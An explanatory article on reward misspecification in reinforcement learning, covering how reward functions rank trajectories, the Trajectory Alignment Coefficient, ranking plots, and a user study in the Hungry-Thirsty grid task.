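# Visual comparison of an expert's trajectory preferences with a reward function's rankings

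## Reward functions and the rankings they imply

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number, the reward, after every step. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the sum of these rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces them, and the agent has no other information about what the task is for.

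A reward function ranks behaviours, whether or not its writer intended it to. Adding up the reward over each of several runs gives a ranking of those runs, which may differ from the ranking preferred by the person who wants the task done. Interfaces for visual comparison show where the two rankings disagree, so that someone can correct the reward. Tests with people are scarce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a plot of the two rankings with eleven practitioners. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the same size on a numerical score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), without the plot. Both studies used hand-written rewards.

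### From step rewards to a ranking

At any moment the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a reward follows. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. One run, or a clip of one, gives a trajectory: the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

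G(τ) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here τ is the trajectory, r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. Changing γ can reverse the order of two trajectories even when the reward function stays the same. For example, one trajectory might have a single reward of 1 at the first step, and another a single reward of 3 ten steps later. Their returns are 1 and about 2.71 at γ = 0.99, but 1 and about 0.32 at γ = 0.8. A ranking therefore depends on both the reward function and the discount factor, and it compares trajectories that start from the same state.

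The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues gives a small driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. When the outcome depends on chance, the expected return replaces the return. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

| Behaviour | Return | Place by return | Likely place for a person |
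|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe nine times in ten, otherwise a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Most people would presumably leave the car parked rather than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs. The sixth is a discordant pair, which a ranking plot would draw as two crossing lines.

A reward function that assigns 10 to a completed trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash gives driving a higher expected return than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. This recklessness is hard to see from the numbers alone, because the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a trip.

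Published reward functions can be much worse. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, worked out returns under nine hand-written rewards from research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. No participants took part: the researchers supplied the preference themselves, on the reasonable presumption that anyone concerned would choose the parked car. They also computed the break-even crash rate for all nine. None of the rewards required driving more safely than a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, and under the strictest, driving would still beat parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real road safety is beside the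 point.)

### Hand-written and learned rewards

A person writing a reward function by hand chooses features, such as progress, collisions or distance from the lane's centre, and gives each a weight. The reward is usually the weighted sum of these features. Its absolute size means little, because doubling every weight doubles every return but doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

A learned reward is a function that an algorithm fits to data, such as human preferences or ranked demonstrations. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave the main argument for learning a reward, which is that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from the task. For example, they may recognise a good landing but be unable to write down what makes it good.

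In the standard procedure a person watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. A model then assigns a reward to every step of both clips, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two sums into a probability that the person will pick A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards along clip A, and "exp" is the exponential function. Equal sums give a probability of one half. Sums of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 for A, and doubling them to 4 and 2 raises it to 0.88. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the ranking, but it determines how far a difference between the sums moves the predicted probability from one half.

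The cross-entropy loss measures how badly those predictions fit the choices that people made:

L = −average of [ y · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) · log P(B ≻ A) ]

The label y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B, so only one of the two terms counts for any pair. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the predicted return of the chosen clips relative to the rejected ones. A learned reward with a low average loss can still rank some pairs in the wrong order, so there can be discordant pairs even in its training data.

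Some recent designs fall between hand-written and learned reward functions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, keep a weighted sum of features that a designer can read and fit only the weights to preferences. Each preference rules out all weights that would rank the pair in the opposite order, and the method picks the next question to roughly halve the remaining possibilities. The paper covers only the procedure and its theory. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a racing game in which a language model writes many reward functions as code. The system keeps those that agree best with stored preferences and trains agents only on them. The pairwise preferences come from another AI model, which judges video and trajectory data, while a person comments on the best agent.

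### Why a bad reward can look sensible

Reward misspecification means that a reward function favours behaviour other than what the expert wants. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how practitioners produce such rewards by hand. The researchers first surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts design reward functions in one-hour sessions.

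The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The number of steps without hunger served as the standard, so nobody had to supply preferences.

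53% of the experts submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. One expert reasoned that the best state is to be neither hungry nor thirsty and the worst is to be both, and gave them rewards of 1.0 and −1.0. The same expert gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. This order seems defensible, but with these values the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

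A rough calculation without discounting shows how that happens. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4 × 4 grid. The agent walks there without getting thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It eats for ten steps and earns 10, then becomes thirsty and loses 9 on the nine-step walk back, at −1.0 per step. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that spends those 28 steps at the water, thirsty for one step in ten, earns about 4.8. Even this trip is luckier than most, since on about six in ten the agent would become thirsty before it reached the food.

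To see this in the four weights, a reader has to know the distances and the odds of thirst, then add up the rewards. Most of the experts did not add them up. Booth and colleagues report that 83% judged how good each state was in itself, and only 30% ever mentioned how reward accumulates.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found more encouraging results among non-experts. They recruited people online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, and gave them small tasks involving a robot, a set of blocks or a self-driving car. Fifteen participants watched a video of the target behaviour and tried to specify it twice, once as a goal, by ticking the facts that should hold at the end, and once as a reward, by filling in a table of points. The researchers then computed what an optimal agent would do with each reward table and checked it against the video. About 47% of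 the reward tables were correct, against 18% of the goals. A common error with goals was to tick something that had been true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In a follow-up with five participants, animations marked the facts that stopped being true, and 67% of rewards and 73% of goals were correct.

Another fifteen people saw a finished goal or reward table and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, which is evidence against any blanket claim that people cannot read a reward function. But the task was fairly easy. It had six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing happened by chance, and participants could see the candidate behaviours. Hungry-Thirsty has only four weights, but it has chance events and 200 steps over which reward adds up, and its designers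 had to think of the bad behaviour themselves.

Participants also disliked writing rewards. In the main specification study, they took about 149 seconds to specify a reward and 82 to specify a goal. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, on a scale from 0 to 20. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ask whether a better interface for rewards would close that gap.

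### Training an agent and watching it

The usual way to check a reward function is to train an agent on it and look at what the agent does. Researchers call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of the trained policy. Its advantage is that it shows the actual result, and it is the only check many practitioners have.

Training an agent is slow. Even in Hungry-Thirsty, a single agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train with the more powerful learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues could test 5,196 reward functions with a simple algorithm but cut the number to 107 for the others. In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues left training out of the participants' sessions because waiting after each change of weights would have made an interactive study impractical.

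Rollouts also make it hard to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training. In the 2023 experiments, one reward function led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another, where the score is the number of steps without hunger during all of training. Anyone who had tried only the weaker algorithm would have rejected the reward. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did far better under some standard algorithm.

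An agent's good behaviour is also weak evidence that its reward function matches the user's preferences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that many reward functions can lead to the desired behaviour in one environment, while only a few of them match those preferences. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, 83% of the experts' rewards were valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they lay in opposite ones. A practitioner who watched an agent only in the easier layout could have missed a flaw in its reward function.

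Learned rewards make the problem harder because there may be no short list of weights to read. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes them as possibly "too complicated to manually inspect". *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney and colleagues, 2023) showed, in simulations without human participants, that a learned reward that worked well for one agent can fail when a new agent trains on it. The methods in the 2020 and 2022 papers compare two reward functions directly, without training an agent, but they measure distance from another reward function, and a correct one to measure from rarely exists outside benchmarks. There is usually a person, however, who can say which of two trajectories is better.

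### The expert and the practitioner

The domain expert who supplies the preferences is often not the person who writes the reward function. The expert knows what good behaviour in the task looks like but usually has no training in reinforcement learning. The practitioner writes, tunes or selects the reward function and trains the agent, and may know little about the task. Rankings suit this division of labour because, as Knox and colleagues note, people find it hard to score trajectories consistently but can sometimes judge quite easily that one is better than another.

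The "expert" may also be more than one person. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those whose interests count, and there is no reason to expect them all to rank trajectories the same way.

A display of disagreement could be useful to both the practitioner and the expert. A practitioner with a hand-written reward wants to know which weight to change. A learned reward may have no such weight, and the remedy is more likely to be further comparisons or a different model. The expert, unlike the practitioner, can look at a pair that the reward ranks differently and say whether they meant the preference they stated. In both studies of eleven practitioners, only the practitioners used the display. In the 2025 study, the "expert" was a ranking that the researchers generated from the task's own score. In the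 2026 study, it was one of the researchers, who had judged pairs of video clips beforehand.

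## How disagreement between two rankings is counted and drawn

The smallest comparison of two rankings uses one pair of trajectories. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a car a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. Anyone who prefers the parked car has found a fault in the reward function.

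Knox and colleagues state the general test that if people agree one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher return. A single exception proves that there is a flaw, but it doesn't show much about how serious the flaw is unless the preference is as strong as most people's preference for not crashing. W. Bradley Knox and James MacGlashan later described more ways to find such mismatches, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that the result is still only yes or no. A reward function that misorders one pair in a thousand fails just as one that misorders every pair does. Muslimani and colleagues proposed TAC to measure the degree of agreement.

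### Counting the pairs

TAC starts from a set of pairs that the expert has judged, either preferring one trajectory or calling the two equal. The practitioner computes the return of both trajectories in each pair and compares the two verdicts:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of concordant pairs, which the expert and the reward function put in the same order.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they put in opposite order.
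- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the expert does have a preference.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that the expert calls equal although their returns differ.

The statistic is Kendall's tau-b, which dates from 1945. Its formula leaves out pairs that are tied in both rankings. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair, −1 means they disagree on every pair, and 0 means there are as many discordant pairs as concordant ones.

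In the driving example, the person and the reward function disagree on one pair out of six: the parked car, with a return of 0, and the gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten, with an expected return of 4. There are no ties:

TAC = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

A practitioner who saw this would probably increase the penalty for a crash. The score then changes as follows:

| Return of a crash | Expected return of the gamble | TAC |
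|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −89 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

At −90 the gamble and the parked car have the same return, so the discordant pair becomes a tie (X₀ = 1) and lowers the score less. Until then, the score doesn't change, even though the practitioner is going in the right direction. This is a problem for an algorithm that improves weights in small steps, so the 2026 paper by Muslimani and colleagues has a smoothed variant, Soft-TAC. A reward of zero everywhere has no score, because all its pairs are tied and the formula divides by zero.

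Without ties, TAC is twice the share of concordant pairs, minus one. Five out of six is 83%, which again gives 0.67. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses this simpler version, with the average reward per step in place of the return because its clips differ in length. Agreement between people gives a sense of how high a score can reasonably go. In the same paper, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of racing agents and agreed with one another about 79% of the time. By this formula, one player's preferences would score about 0.57 against another's, so a reward function that scored 0.6 would agree with a player about as well as other players do.

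### Drawing the same pairs

A ranking plot has two vertical axes, one for the expert's ranking and one for the reward function's, with the best place at the top of each. A straight line connects each trajectory's place on one axis to its place on the other. In the driving example, the safe trip is a horizontal line at the top and the crash is a horizontal line at the bottom. The line for the parked car falls from second place to third, while the line for the gamble rises from third to second, so the two lines cross.

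A crossing always means a discordant pair, as long as there are no ties. Take any two lines. The one that starts higher on the expert's axis belongs to the trajectory that the expert prefers. If the reward function agrees, that line also ends higher, and two straight lines that start and end in the same order can't cross. If the reward function disagrees, the line that started higher ends lower, so the two must cross, and straight lines can cross only once. The number of crossings is therefore Q, all other pairs are concordant, and the formula becomes:

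TAC = 1 − 2 × crossings / pairs

With one crossing among six pairs, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The number of pairs grows quickly, since n trajectories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the 2025 study, practitioners used a plot that compared twelve trajectories, which make 66 pairs, so each crossing lowered the score by only 0.03.

Counting crossings by eye can mislead in two ways. First, several lines can cross at the same point. If the reward function exactly reverses the expert's ranking, all the lines meet in the middle of the plot, and a reader sees one crossing where the formula includes dozens. Second, a tie makes two lines end at the same place, where they touch without crossing. With a crash at −90, the plot of the driving example has no crossings, yet TAC is 0.91.

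The plot also distinguishes faults that have the same score. Suppose another reward function penalizes fuel use so heavily that a safe trip has a return of −1, while staying parked still has 0 and a crash −50. The gamble's expected return is now 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−50) = −5.9.

| Behaviour | Expert's place | Place under the original reward | Place with the fuel charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 1 | 2 |
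| Staying parked | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gamble | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Crash | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both reward functions have one discordant pair and a TAC of 0.67, but they need different fixes. An agent that maximised the reward with the fuel charge would always stay parked, so that reward needs a lower fuel charge. An agent that maximised the original reward would drive even if one trip in ten ended in a crash, so that reward needs a higher penalty for crashing. On the plot, the X is at the top with the fuel charge and in the middle without it.

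The pattern of crossings can be as informative as their position. With six trajectories and three crossings, TAC is 0.6. The crossings might be three separate X's, each between neighbours in the ranking, which could mean the reward function is merely imprecise. Or a single steep line might cross three others because the reward function ranks the expert's sixth choice third. The practitioner can then examine that one trajectory, with a good chance of finding a feature in it that is rewarded too highly.

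### What a ranking leaves out

Neither the score nor the plot shows how much returns differ or how strongly the expert prefers one trajectory to another. The gamble's return is higher than the parked car's by 4 when the crash penalty is 50 and by 0.1 when it is 89, but the plots are identical. Among twelve trajectories, a reward function could rank a fatal crash one place above a safe but slow drive, order every other pair correctly, and score 0.97. The yes-or-no test on one well-chosen pair is better at detecting that kind of fault.

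Including gambles in the ranking recovers some of the lost information about size. If the driving example had only its three certain outcomes, the safe trip, the parked car and the crash, the reward function would order them exactly as the expert does and TAC would be 1. The fault appears only when the expert also ranks a gamble between the safe trip and the crash. Knox and colleagues convert the break-even crash rate, here one trip in six, into a distance. That rate means five safe trips for every crash, so if crashes happen halfway through a trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash. For 10 km trips, that is one crash every 55 km, which someone with no training in reinforcement learning can immediately reject.

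Behaviour that nobody sampled can't appear in the score or on the plot. In one of Knox's slides, an agent on a grid should reach a goal as quickly as possible and gets a reward of 1 for every step towards it. If the goal is five steps away, walking straight there gives a return of 5, stopping after three steps gives 3, and never moving gives 0. An expert would rank these three runs the same way, so the plot would have three horizontal lines and TAC would be 1. But an agent that walks four steps and then shuffles back and forth for the rest of a 100-step run collects 52. An agent in training would find that behaviour quickly, but a person choosing examples of good and bad walking might never think of it.

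### When the expert has judged only some pairs

A ranking plot gives every trajectory a place on the axis, so it requires a complete ranking from the expert, which often doesn't exist. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person prefers A to C and B to C but has never compared A with B. Drawing the axis would mean placing A above B, B above A, or both at the same height, and each choice adds a judgement the person never made. If the reward function ordered A and B the other way, the plot would show a crossing that doesn't correspond to any disagreement.

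TAC needs no axis, because Muslimani and colleagues (2026) define it only on the list of judged pairs. If the reward function ranks A above C and C above B, one of the two judged pairs is concordant and the other discordant, so the score is 0. The measure suits experts who watch two clips at a time, but the practitioner loses the overview that the plot gives.

A list can also contain circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The 2025 definition assumes this doesn't happen, and such preferences can't be placed in order along an axis. Any reward function must get at least one of these three pairs wrong, so its TAC can be at most 0.33. A low TAC may therefore come from the expert's preferences rather than the reward function, and a practitioner can't tell which from the number alone.

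### Changes that should not affect the score

Practitioners often change a reward function without meaning to change the task, and a score that changed each time would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect the score.

Adding a constant to every reward, however, can change how runs are ranked. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it leaves TAC unchanged when runs never end, because adding β to each step's reward adds β/(1 − γ) to every return. According to Knox's slides, the shift preserves the set of best policies on the condition that all possible runs from a given state have the same length. The grid example doesn't meet that condition. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return for walking straight to the goal, which takes five steps, from 5 to 0. It lowers the return for shuffling back and forth from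 52 to −48, which reverses the ranking of the two runs.

A more useful alteration is potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward so that the agent learns faster. The practitioner gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Each step then earns an extra amount that depends on the change in potential from the state s to the next state s′:

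r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, nearly all of these extras cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms with Φ(s₁) disappear, and the same happens at every later step. If the run never ends, only the potential of the starting state is left:

G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

All runs from the same starting state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Runs from different starting states may lose different amounts, which can change their order. For example, returns of 10 and 8 become 5 and 8 if the first run starts in a state with potential 5 and the second in a state with potential 0.

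When the start state is random, the average potential over the possible start states replaces Φ(s₀). Muslimani and colleagues prove that no potential-based shaping changes TAC if both members of every pair have the same start-state distribution, meaning the same probability of beginning in each state. If the distributions differ for a pair, some choice of potentials will reverse that pair's ranking. Muslimani and colleagues therefore fixed the starting position when they collected trajectories for their own study.

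The proof covers infinite runs. When a run stops after T steps, a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T) is left, where Φ(s_T) is the potential of the last state. In Hungry-Thirsty, where runs stop after 200 steps and γ is 0.99, the remainder is about 13% of that potential, so shaping could still reverse the ranking of two trajectories with nearly equal returns.

### Distances between reward functions

Other researchers had already built measures that ignore shaping and show how much two reward functions differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduced DARD. STARC is a later family of such distances. All of them need a trusted reward function as the reference, so they suit a practitioner who wants to know whether a modified reward function still matches the original. TAC uses the expert's preferences as the reference,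 so the expert has to spend time giving them. It can also compare two reward functions if the preferences come from one of them.

Another reason to look at many trajectories, and not only at the best behaviour, is that two reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy and still rank mediocre behaviour quite differently. Muslimani and colleagues argue that this matters for agents that learn while in use, because much of their behaviour is mediocre.

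### How many trajectories are enough

Nobody can rank every trajectory, so TAC is always computed from a sample. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing varied trajectories. For Hungry-Thirsty, they took runs from agents that had trained for only part of the usual time and sorted them into three groups by the number of steps without hunger (below 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or more). An optimal agent averages about 96 such steps. They used four runs from each group, for a sample of twelve.

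They then tested how well small samples of trajectories reproduce the scores from a large one. They computed TAC for 54 hand-written reward functions. Of these, 31 came from the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues, and the rest were variants and additions. They recruited no participants and used the number of steps without hunger in place of an expert's preferences. For each sample size, they drew 50 samples and measured how closely the order of the 54 scores matched their order when computed from 1,200 trajectories.

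| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with the scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The correlation is again a version of Kendall's tau, this time between two rankings of reward functions. Leaving ties aside, 0.828 means that a sample of 12 trajectories puts about 9% of pairs of reward functions in the wrong order. With 25 trajectories this falls to about 3%, but the expert has about twice as many to rank. Twelve trajectories seem enough to tell a good reward function from a poor one, but too few to choose between two with similar scores. The correlation measures only order, so it doesn't show whether the scores from small samples are too high or too low.

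All of these results come from one layout of a 4 × 4 grid. The Gran Turismo paper reports a harder test, using reward functions written by a language model and 400 preferences from another AI model, whose judgements matched those of human players about 74% of the time. The researchers checked whether the reward function with the higher TAC also trained the agent that the second model preferred. TAC predicted this comfortably better than guessing only once it was calculated from about 100 preferences. Their own system had never collected more than 40, and they concluded that filtering reward functions by TAC had probably contributed little to its results. The two tests measure different things, since a score can be stable from sample to sample and still poorly predict what training will produce.

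The choice of trajectories can matter even more than their number. For *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor generated 10,000 runs of the Hungry-Thirsty task and grouped them by quality. They then compared the ranking under each human-written reward function with that of a simple reference reward that depended only on hunger. They found that 5% of the reward functions were misaligned on the best runs and 78% on the worst. Both percentages depend on the threshold for "misaligned" and come from a student project on a single task, but the gap is very wide. An earlier workshop paper from the same laboratory, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), first proposed TAC and set out to measure how common misalignment is in human-written reward functions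 and how it affects training.

One possible reason comes from the expert-written reward that makes an agent drink forever. It gives −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1.0 for being neither. In one hypothetical bad run, the agent eats for 5 steps without being thirsty, is only hungry for 45, and is hungry and thirsty for the other 150. Its undiscounted return is 5 + 13.5 − 150 = −131.5. In an even worse run, the agent never eats but drinks often enough to be thirsty for only 20 of its 200 steps, so its return is 54 − 20 = 34. The reward function therefore ranks the second run far above the first, even though the first is better by the task's own measure because the agent ate for 5 steps. In bad runs the agent is hungry almost all the time, so the return depends mostly on thirst, which isn't part of the goal. A practitioner who ranked only successful runs could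 easily miss this, although an untrained agent will produce plenty of bad ones.

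## A ranking plot for choosing between rewards in Hungry-Thirsty

Only one study has tested a ranking plot with practitioners, and it used the Hungry-Thirsty grid. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues showed eleven practitioners two hand-written reward functions at a time and asked them to choose the one that better matched a domain expert's preferences. In some rounds they saw only the reward functions. In others they also saw the TAC of each function, with or without a ranking plot.

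All eleven participants had done research in reinforcement learning, nine had taken a graduate course in it, and three had applied it at work. Each worked under all three conditions. This within-subjects design suits a small group because it compares people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less. But what someone learns under one condition can help them under the next. Most sessions took place in person, and each lasted about 90 minutes.

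### What participants saw

Participants first read a description of Hungry-Thirsty, took a short quiz and played the game to confirm that they understood the rules. The researchers then told them they would be working with a domain expert and showed them the expert's ranking of twelve trajectories, with a video clip of each. The researchers had produced this ranking themselves by counting the steps without hunger in each trajectory, and no person had judged the clips.

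The agent was free of hunger for 1 of its 200 steps in the worst of the twelve runs and for 90 in the best. The paper's appendix lists eleven of the twelve counts, and two of those are 56, so even this ranking seems to contain a tie. All the runs used one layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners and the agent starting at the water.

After this review, participants made four choices under each condition, with a different pair of rewards each time. They could always go back to the expert's ranking and the clips, so even in the condition that showed only the rewards, they could in principle compare the rankings by hand. One participant noticed this and said that doing so on paper "could be very hard and time-consuming".

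### How a crossing could lead to a choice

The two rewards in one of the study's pairs, here called A and B, differed in a single number. The table's last two columns describe two invented runs. In the eating run, the agent walks back and forth between food and water, while in the drinking run it stays at the water almost all the time.

| State of the agent | Reward A | Reward B | Steps in the eating run | Steps in the drinking run |
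|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 | 67 | 20 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 179 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 3.25 | 3.25 | 7 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 59 | 1 |

The eating run has 66 steps without hunger and the drinking run has 1, so the expert ranks the eating run first. Without discounting, reward A gives the eating run a return of −17.25 and the drinking run −95, which matches the expert's order. Reward B gives them 83.25 and 173.5, which reverses the order because the extra 1.5, though small, is added 179 times in the drinking run.

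A participant who saw only the two rewards would have to anticipate this. The 1.5 doesn't look wrong, because reward B still orders the four states sensibly from worst to best. The researchers had looked for rewards that rank the states by how good each one seems in itself, as Booth and colleagues had observed most experts doing. They also looked for rewards on different scales. For example, one pair set −0.05, 0.2, 1 and 1 against −0.5, −0.5, 10 and 10, where the larger numbers are only a distraction.

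With TAC, a participant would presumably see a lower score for reward B and could choose reward A without knowing why. The ranking plot can show the reason. The line for the drinking run would start near the bottom of the expert's axis and stay near the bottom under reward A, but under reward B it would climb past the lines for better runs. The participant could then watch the clip of that run, see the agent standing at the water, and look for the reward value it gets for being there.

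A plot with twelve lines takes more effort to read than one with two, but a reader can still follow each line. Booth and colleagues published a much denser ranking plot in 2023, with a line for each of 5,196 reward functions. One axis showed how well agents performed when they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and the other showed the same for a discount factor of 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau-b was 0.07), so nearly half of all pairs of lines crossed. The plot showed this lack of correlation well, but readers could pick out only the two reward functions that the researchers had highlighted. Anyone who wants to find the fault in a reward has to follow individual lines, so a ranking plot used for that purpose is probably limited to a few dozen trajectories.

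### How the researchers decided which reward was better

A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward spent more steps not hungry than agents trained on the other one. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA), tried 18 combinations of settings, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They averaged the results so that the comparison wouldn't depend on one lucky combination. This was sensible because the same reward had performed very differently under different algorithms in the 2023 experiments.

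These are five of the twelve pairs. The four numbers in each reward are in the same order as in the table above.

| Better reward | Steps without hunger after training | Worse reward | Steps without hunger after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1 | 39.1 | −1, 0, 0.5, 1 | 30.8 |
| −5, 0, 3.25, 5 | 31.6 | −5, 1.5, 3.25, 5 | 1.2 |
| −0.4, −0.5, 0, 1 | 44.3 | −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 1.2 |
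| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 49.7 | −0.05, 0.2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| −0.5, −0.5, 10, 10 | 51.8 | −0.05, 0.2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |

In all twelve pairs, the reward that led to better agents at the end of training also led to better performance across all of training, so the correct choice was the same by either measure.

### Results

| | Reward only | Reward and TAC | Reward, TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
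| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Mean time for the choices, in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

When participants saw only the rewards, they chose the better one 65% of the time, and six of the eleven did no better than chance. TAC raised the share of right choices to 93%, and TAC with the plot raised it to 95%. Both gains over the reward-only condition are statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks at how each person's result changed (p = 0.01 for TAC and p = 0.006 for TAC with the plot). For TAC with the plot, the test statistic was 28, the value that results if seven people improved and four stayed the same, so nobody seems to have chosen worse in that condition than with the rewards alone.

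After each condition, participants filled in a modified NASA-TLX. It had the six standard questions on how demanding the work felt, and three more on their confidence, how helpful the information was and how easily they could use it. Average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with TAC (p = 0.003) and to 1.83 with TAC and the plot (p = 0.02).

Participants took almost three minutes per choice in the reward-only condition and about a minute and a half with TAC, with or without the plot. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.04 for TAC and 0.07 for TAC with the plot, and Muslimani and colleagues used a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05 because they were making several comparisons. Six participants spent more time in the reward-only condition than in the others and still chose less well there.

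These times also leave out the work of ranking the trajectories, as the researchers acknowledge. The ranking took no expert's time in this study because a program could count the steps without hunger. If a real expert needed a minute for each of twelve clips, the ranking would take 12 minutes. TAC saved about 82 seconds per choice, so it would take about nine choices to make up that time. Ranking would therefore be more worthwhile in a long project than for a single decision between two rewards.

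### The figures in the abstract

Muslimani and colleagues claim in their abstract that TAC reduced workload by 1.5 times and raised the success rate by 41%, and that 82% of users preferred it. The first two figures don't quite match the means in the paper, and the third needs some explanation.

Dividing 3.19 by 1.96 gives 1.6, and dividing it by 1.83 gives 1.7, so the abstract slightly understates the drop in workload. A ratio is a poor way to describe the drop, though, because the scale starts at 1. If the same answers were on a scale from 0 to 6, the first two means would be 2.19 and 0.96, and their ratio would be 2.3. It is clearer to say that workload fell by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale with TAC and by about 1.4 with TAC and the plot.

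An increase in the success rate from 0.65 to 0.93 is 43%, and an increase from 0.65 to 0.95 is 46%. The 41% probably comes from unrounded numbers. Eleven people each made four choices under each condition, which gives 44 choices per condition. If 29 were right without help and 41 were right with TAC, the increase is 41%. The success rate without help would then be 0.659, which the paper may have truncated to 0.65 instead of rounding to 0.66. The 41% is a relative increase, and the absolute gain is about 28 percentage points.

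The 82% matches the combined vote for the two conditions with TAC on the question of which condition gave the most useful information. Together, those conditions got even more votes on the other questions, with ten of eleven for improving people's understanding of the rewards, ten for being less mentally demanding, and all eleven for making the choice easier. The paper reports that all these totals are significantly higher than those for the reward-only condition.

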